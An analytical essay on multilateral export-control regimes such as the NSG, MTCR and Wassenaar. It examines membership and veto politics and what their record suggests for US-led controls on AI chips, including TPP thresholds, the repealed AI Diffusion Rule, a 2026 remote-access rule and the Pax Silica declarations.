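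The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both bids failed because neither country is in the NPT. That was the stated objection, and states such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand seem to have held it sincerely. China had another reason. In January 2015 Chinese officials told Hibbs that China would not support India in the NSG as long as the United States kept China out of the MTCR. Other members and Indian diplomats suspected that broader rivalry also played a part, including a fear that an NSG seat would strengthen India's claim to a permanent place on the UN Security Council.

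India joined the MTCR a few days after the Seoul plenary and can now veto China's admission there, just as China can veto India's admission to the NSG. The two governments could agree not to veto each other, and both regimes might gain, but such a deal would have little to do with either country's export record.

### Does a seat turn a critic into a supporter?

Supporters of admitting strong outsiders hope that a state that helps make the rules will defend them and apply them at home. A sceptic would say the policy weakens the opposition, because the regimes give seats to the developing countries most able to cause trouble, and the other developing countries lose their best advocates.

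Some NSG members still support the Non-Aligned Movement's positions. Brazil, China and South Africa all voted for the 2024 UN resolution that criticised export restrictions. Of the countries in the last table, only Argentina voted against it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024) opens by describing China's work as a member of the NSG, then endorses the Non-Aligned call for universal agreements in place of closed groups. Hibbs reports that the movement also passes its views to its members and observers inside the NSG, hoping to influence the guidelines and lists. Outside states therefore have sympathetic members within the group, which no seminar has given them.

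But it is harder to find anything these friends have obtained for others, and they have done better for themselves. When the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, it asked buyers to have an additional protocol but accepted a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative for the time being. Argentina and Brazil run such an arrangement together, and neither had signed an additional protocol. Egypt dislikes the same condition and has no comparable way around it. The difference is partly fair because the joint inspections are real, but it is the best evidence for the sceptics' view because it shows that a member can make sure a rule takes account of its own situation.

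States have a mixed record of following a group's rules after joining. Not long after Russia joined the MTCR in 1995, other governments accused it of breaching the guidelines with exports to India and Iran. After China joined the NSG, it sold reactors to Pakistan, which most members considered a breach of the group's rules. Older members have done similar things. France, for example, was accused of breaching the MTCR guidelines by selling Storm Shadow cruise missiles to the United Arab Emirates. Countries can also adopt a group's controls without joining. China took some of its drone controls from the Wassenaar list, although it doesn't belong to that group.

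The prospect of admission probably influences a state most before it joins. Turkey entered the NSG at the same time as it settled a dispute with the United States over Turkish companies that had helped the Khan network. India matched its control lists to those of the regimes while seeking the waiver and then membership. Applicants have a reason to make changes because members can offer admission in exchange. Once members admit a state, they lose most of that leverage. Wassenaar's founding document has a procedure for admitting a state but none for removing one, and a member facing expulsion could presumably veto the decision.

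Members also have a reason to admit transit countries that export little themselves. Brockmann points out that effective enforcement often depends on intelligence about who is trying to buy what, and that only members receive this intelligence. This is a better reason to admit such countries than the hope that they will stop complaining at the UN.

### The price of another veto

Each new member is another government that can block proposals. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal. A group of seven, the NSG's original size, would then pass about 93% of proposals, and a group of 48 about 62%. Real objections are not independent, because allies tend to object together and a single determined government may object to everything in a certain field. Brockmann warns against blaming size alone. Hibbs is more pessimistic and doubts that the NSG could work by consensus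 if it kept admitting countries with little nuclear industry.

Russia's recent conduct supports Brockmann's caution. SIPRI considers Russia's veto of new control-list items arguably the most significant problem the regimes face. But of the NSG, Wassenaar and the MTCR, only the MTCR admitted Russia as a later member. Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar and one of the NSG's first seven governments, so refusing new members would not have kept it out of either group.

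The blocking is serious, but members of Wassenaar and the NSG still amended existing list entries in 2025. They have struggled to add new technologies, where delay does the most harm. Some members have responded with their own controls on quantum computers and 3D-printing equipment, so outside states face stricter rules with no common list to consult.

The United States, like Russia, has pulled back. SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The regime can survive one member's obstruction for some time, but losing the United States, its main source of technical proposals and intelligence, would do more damage.

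In June 2026, SIPRI suggested that members of the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group review China's applications to join. China had recently used its own export controls on critical minerals to retaliate against the United States and Japan. SIPRI hopes that steps towards including China might encourage China to give up controls that go well beyond the agreed lists. SIPRI admits that this would be very difficult at present.

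There is also a technical argument for including China. When Wassenaar members consider adding an item to the control list, they ask whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, because controls achieve little if they can. As Chinese companies make more advanced goods, fewer items will pass that test. American drone makers have long complained that Chinese and Israeli competitors outside the MTCR win orders that American companies have to turn down.

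The objection to admitting China is that it would gain a veto over entries on semiconductors and chip-making equipment, the goods that the United States and its allies most want to deny it. A second veto might do fairly little harm while Russia is blocking new entries anyway, but China would keep its seat permanently, even if Russia's policy changed. The United States, Japan and India would each have their own reasons to refuse, and any one of them could prevent China's admission to either regime.

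The members could make the choice easier by offering less than full membership. Under the NSG's 1993 rules, a state that had accepted only the first part of the guidelines could attend plenaries but took part only as an observer when members discussed the second part. Similar status for China would let its experts comment on draft entries and hear the members' objections to its exports, without giving it a vote. China might well refuse, because it has asked for a full part in making the rules. Neither the MTCR nor Wassenaar has an observer category, so the members would have to create one by consensus.

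## What the record suggests for governments that control AI chips

AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, have no supplier regime. The United States writes most of the rules, and a few allies restrict the machines that make the chips. Since December 2025, a loose American-led group called Pax Silica has been trying to bring the suppliers together. These arrangements are new enough that governments can still change them, so the older regimes' experience could be useful, though chips differ from reactor parts in ways that limit the comparison.

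### Why a few states can restrict AI chips

A handful of companies dominate each stage of making advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers want, using design software largely from other American companies. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan. It needs machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Japanese and American companies supply much of the other equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

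A government that controls one of these steps can hold up the rest. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips made in other countries with American software or equipment, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Thailand may need an American licence. In 1975 several countries could each build a complete reactor, so the nuclear suppliers had to persuade one another. With chips, the United States can act first and negotiate afterwards, and it has usually done so.

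This advantage may not last. China already makes AI chips, though fewer and less advanced ones, and is trying to replace every foreign step.

### From American rules to parallel lists

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell China powerful AI chips and the machines to make them. The rule covered a chip if it calculated fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at 400. A year later the United States dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

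The United States published these rules but invited comments only after adopting them. It offered China no conditions under which the controls would end.

American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese companies had taken the orders. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that none of them has published. Japan then proposed controls on 23 types of equipment, took public comments and put the rules into force in July. The Dutch government followed in September with controls on certain machines for printing circuits. Neither country named China in its rules. A Chinese manufacturer could look up which machines needed a licence, but not what the three governments had promised one another. In its secrecy, the understanding is closer to the London meetings of 1975 than to today's Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

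Governments would normally have agreed on such controls through Wassenaar, but Russia was blocking new entries. Several members instead added similar entries to their national lists, and the European Union (EU) later did the same. In September 2024 the United States published new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls, it exempted exports to those that had done so from the licence requirement. A public table shows which countries qualify. The NSG has never offered its adherents such an exemption. But the first countries to qualify were all close allies, and the exemption does little for a country that only wants to buy AI chips.

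The United States has since become a less active partner. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had limited travel to Wassenaar meetings from March 2025 and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". President Biden's administration also often went beyond the agreed lists, but it supported the regimes' work. SIPRI warns that controls adopted outside the regimes bypass the members' shared process for assessing a technology and comparing how governments apply the rules. Excluded states also have no regime chair to write to about such controls.

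The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, proposes working with partner countries so that they apply American restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking machines. SIPRI notes that some American observers expect this to fail unless the United States resumes serious talks with those governments. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

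### A published ranking of countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each remaining country got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.

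A country in the middle group could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. A data-centre company could apply for approved status if it met published standards for guarding its buildings and networks. Small orders did not count against the quota. A government in the middle group therefore knew roughly what it could buy and how to get more, although the United States was vaguer about how a country might reach the top group.

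Companies and allied governments protested. The middle group included India, Israel, Singapore and Poland, even though Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally repealed it 18 months later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes continuing doubt in the meantime about which parts still applied.

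The episode shows a drawback of openness that the NSG has mostly avoided. When a supplier publishes a ranking, every government can see which of its neighbours the supplier trusts more. But a published ranking also gives a government something specific to contest. After the withdrawal, countries that wanted large numbers of chips had to negotiate with Washington one at a time, and a government with little to offer was probably worse off than it would have been under a quota.

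### Chip sales as a bargaining counter

American policy towards China itself has changed several times since then. In April 2025 the United States privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay below the thresholds. The public learned of this from the company's notice to investors. In July officials said they would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. The next month the Commerce Department published rules for reviewing such sales case by case.

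The two governments have also traded concessions on their controls. In late 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on critical minerals, both for a year. By November 2026 they were bargaining again. Three days before the two countries' leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the Trump administration considered China's easing of its rare-earth restrictions insufficient.

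If a chip is too dangerous to sell to China's army, a 25% payment does not make it safer, though there are security arguments for selling China some chips, such as keeping its companies dependent on American suppliers. The NSG's members also changed a rule for a powerful country when they gave India its waiver, but they got inspections at eight more reactors and a public list of promises in return. China's hold on critical minerals has been its best route to milder treatment, and few other excluded states have anything comparable to withhold.

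### The rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips have a gap because a company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer that cannot import H100s can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. On 15 November 2026 the US government announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later.

The rule has two main parts. The first, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social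 media companies use to recommend products or posts. Data centres that already supply the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The second part affects even buyers with no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. No licence is needed if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system.

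Governments and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, but their comments may not go to the officials with the most say over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's usual term for AI.) The Bureau's summary gives diversion as the reason for choosing the five countries but doesn't explain how one of them could come off the list.

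### Pax Silica and its signatories

On the day of the announcement, Singapore, the United States and eight other participants in Pax Silica signed a declaration about protecting AI supply chains. According to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, the initiative aims to secure everything that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Argentina among those that joined later.

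India also joined late, about two months after the launch. It signed on 20 February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The NSG has kept India waiting for more than ten years, but existing signatories give up little when another country signs the Pax Silica declaration, because signing brings neither a veto nor a guaranteed supply of chips.

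The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short public text with no control list and no criteria for admission. Its signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but do not define a trusted partner. They also endorse cooperation in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but considers it better placed than its alternatives. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian observers saw it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, whereas the US State Department has always presented it as about AI more broadly.

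The newer text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, brings the group closer to export controls. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the ten signatories adopted a common framework for identifying technologies that need protection. These include any that could create "undue economic leverage" if hostile actors acquired them, a much broader test than the NSG's. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed along with all seven founders. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not. China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories an "exclusive small circle", much the same charge China makes against the older groups.

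Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Signing lets a government associate itself with the project without joining, somewhat like adherence at the NSG. But adherents at least promise to apply a particular set of rules, so other governments can tell whether they do.

| Measure | What outside states can read | Chance to comment first | Route to better treatment | December 2026 |
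|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls since 2022 | Rules and thresholds | No | None for China as a country | In force, often amended |
| 2023 understanding with Japan and the Netherlands | Only the national rules that followed | On Japan's draft rules | Individual licences | Text unpublished |
| Parallel national lists | The lists | Varies by country | US exemption for equivalent controls | EU has adopted its own entries |
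| AI Diffusion Rule | Groups, quotas and security standards | No | Bigger quotas; approved status for companies | Repealed, never enforced |
| Bargaining with China | Announcements and some rules | No | Depends on a government's leverage | Unsettled |
| Remote-access rule | Rule and threshold | No; comments open until 19 January 2027 | Individual licences | In force |
| MATCH Act | The bill | Through lobbying Congress | Mainly concerns supplier states | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
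| Pax Silica | Both declarations | Not publicly | Signing, on no published criteria | 25 signatories by August |

The table covers only public consultation. The United States may well have talked privately to Singapore before restricting sales to it, but if so, Singapore's place in Pax Silica did not prevent the restrictions.

### Three proposals for a chip regime

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* argues for a small coalition. Elcano, a Spanish think tank, says that EU countries and like-minded suppliers such as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada have no formal way to coordinate outside the existing regimes and mostly talk alongside other meetings. Elcano wants a standing mechanism in which they could set stricter criteria, update lists faster and deal with matters the regimes do not cover, such as investment in sensitive industries.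 The old regimes would continue alongside it, since suppliers still need somewhere to negotiate with Russia and China.

Such a group could act faster because Russia would have no veto. Elcano considers the cartel charge unfair but sees a need to win over outside states. It suggests offering them advantages, such as technology, investment or a place in supply chains, in return for endorsing a statement of principles. It also finds that governments talk more constructively one at a time, away from the pressure of their regional groups at the UN. Elcano acknowledges that restricted membership can create a parallel market in which excluded suppliers sell under their own guidelines. China would be the obvious seller of chips in such a market. Elcano's list of like-minded suppliers also omits Taiwan, without which a chip coalition would make little sense.

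Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 article in Lawfare, proposes more of a bargain. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology under international supervision, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member states would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI to protect public safety, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Members would therefore restrict their own companies as well as foreign buyers. The NSG requires nothing comparable of the nuclear-weapon states among its members.

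A chip regime built on this idea could publish its thresholds, let outside states adhere, and promise them chips or computing power if they accepted inspection. The diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to this. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and check their serial numbers, but they can't tell by looking whether the chips are being used to read X-rays or design a missile. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model they are training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots against the developer's training records. No international agency does this yet. Checking only where the chips are and who rents them might be enough for a country whose main risk is smuggling or resale to China.

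Atoms for Peace is also an awkward precedent. Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test in the same period, when suppliers shared nuclear technology generously. But a supplier can cut off rented computing power in seconds, which it could not do with a reactor.

China wants the United Nations to have the central role. 万 and 曹 reported that after the newest peaceful-uses resolution passed, China's spokesman offered to work with all parties to implement it fully and effectively. China's plans for replacing the regimes are vague. SIPRI observed in April 2026 that China's messaging in 2022 had left open creating alternatives, whereas the 2024 resolution mentioned only "guiding principles". China also suggested universal membership in 2022, which Elcano considers unworkable "under any circumstances".

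Of the three proposals, only a UN process would guarantee chip buyers a say. But the General Assembly can't order anyone to sell chips. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all voted against the 2024 resolution, and Taiwan has no seat at the UN. China has already tried another global body, the World Trade Organization, where it requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls. The United States answers that the organisation should not judge its national security.

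China's own export controls make its proposal harder to trust. According to SIPRI, China added more than 50 companies and other organisations to one of its blacklists in 2025, compared with four the year before. It now claims authority over some Chinese-origin goods after they leave China, a practice it used to criticise the United States for. European importers of critical minerals have complained of long delays and of officials asking for photographs of their production lines. If China offered to apply the same guiding principles to its mineral licences as to American chip licences, other governments would have more reason to take the proposal seriously.

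### Where the comparison with nuclear goods fails

The NSG could build on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which nearly every country had signed. The treaty contained a promise that buyers could cite. It also gave suppliers a standard to apply, since most buyers had already accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Chips have no equivalent of either. A supplier that wanted to offer access in return for safeguards would first have to design the safeguards, find someone to carry them out and persuade buyers to accept them. That could take years. Even with a treaty, the nuclear suppliers took some time to interpret the NPT's Article III.2.

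Chip controls also target particular countries. The older regimes write rules that apply to any buyer, as SIPRI stresses, whereas the remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese company can't change that by keeping better records. Adherence and outreach are therefore of little use to China, because the United States objects to China having the computing power at all. They are much more relevant to Malaysia or Brazil, which the United States worries about as routes to China. Those governments can address that concern by policing re-exports and checking who rents their data centres.

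The NSG has controlled vacuum pumps by the width of their inlets for many years, because pump technology changes slowly. Chip thresholds go out of date much sooner. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the new limit of 12 million TPP equals about 330 of them, or 760 of the older H100s. The rule becomes stricter with each generation of chips, even if nobody amends it. A group of 48 governments that needed unanimity for every adjustment would be too slow to keep up. Publishing a threshold also gives designers a target, as Nvidia showed with the 400-gigabyte chip. Secret thresholds would be worse, because companies cannot obey them. But the supplier governments could publish a date for reviewing each threshold and the evidence they intend to consider.

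Suspicion about motive is harder to address. NSG members deny wanting to keep other countries behind, but American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its statement of purpose. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks posted by the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". Outreach will not convince a Brazilian official that American controls have nothing to do with commerce. This ambition does help some buyers, though. A country that wants its technology to be the global default has to sell it widely, and every unexplained refusal to a middle-income country makes a Chinese offer look better.

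Chips have far more civilian uses than most NSG-listed equipment. A data centre may serve banks, hospitals and film studios as well as a weapons laboratory. Denying it chips to stop the laboratory would also hurt the civilian users, so suppliers have a stronger reason than in the nuclear case to look for alternatives to refusal. Nuclear suppliers found one when they sold enriched fuel instead of enrichment plants. Chip suppliers could similarly keep the chips and rent out computing power from a trusted data centre. Customers would depend on the supplier, as they do when they buy fuel. The offer would be more attractive if they could choose among several suppliers.

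### A data centre in Thailand

Suppose a Thai company with no Chinese customers wants 1,000 H100s for a data centre near Bangkok that will serve hospitals, universities and banks. It orders the machines from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The manufacturer has to apply to the US Commerce Department because Thailand is one of the five listed countries, and the department refuses.

Under American regulations, officials who intend to refuse an application must first tell the applicant in writing. The letter gives the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. It should also mention any changes that would make the sale acceptable. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal after a final refusal. But the applicant is the Taiwanese manufacturer, so the Thai company learns whatever the manufacturer chooses to pass on, and the Thai government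 has no right to be told anything. The Thai government can read the rule, submit a comment by 19 January and raise the case with American diplomats.

Under NSG-style practice, Thailand could also read a list of the factors that officials weigh, such as its laws on re-exporting chips, the company's checks on its customers and any record of missing chips. It could declare that it would apply the same controls, and the suppliers' chair might visit Bangkok to discuss them. When the suppliers changed a threshold, they might publish a table with their reasons.

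The Thai government still would not learn why this order failed, because NSG members do not share their reasons with outside states. Under American law, the exporter already learns more than the NSG tells any outside state. The NSG's practice could even hurt the company, since a denial notification would warn the other suppliers about it. That would matter less for chips than for pumps, because most advanced chips fall under American rules anyway and a Chinese seller outside the group would welcome the order.

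A better arrangement would borrow the NSG's published factors and explain refusals more fully than the NSG does. When it refused a licence, the United States could send Thailand a short notice saying whether its concern was the company, the site or the country's controls in general. It could also publish conditions for lifting the licence requirement. For example, Thailand might have to police re-exports of chips, and its data centres might have to report their largest customers and let auditors count the machines twice a year. After a year without a serious breach, approved data centres could buy chips without individual licences. The seven steps in India's waiver were also public, but these conditions would be open to any country in the same position. In the meantime, the hospitals could rent computing power from a data centre abroad.

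Governments would also need to address ownership. If an American company owned the same building and served the same hospitals, it could import the 1,000 chips today without a licence, as long as the exporter filed its reports. One security argument for this exemption is that the United States can punish an American company more easily than a Thai one. But the exemption steers Thailand's computing business towards American companies, and Thai competitors will notice. The diffusion rule, despite its faults, would have let a Thai company apply for approved status if it met published security standards.
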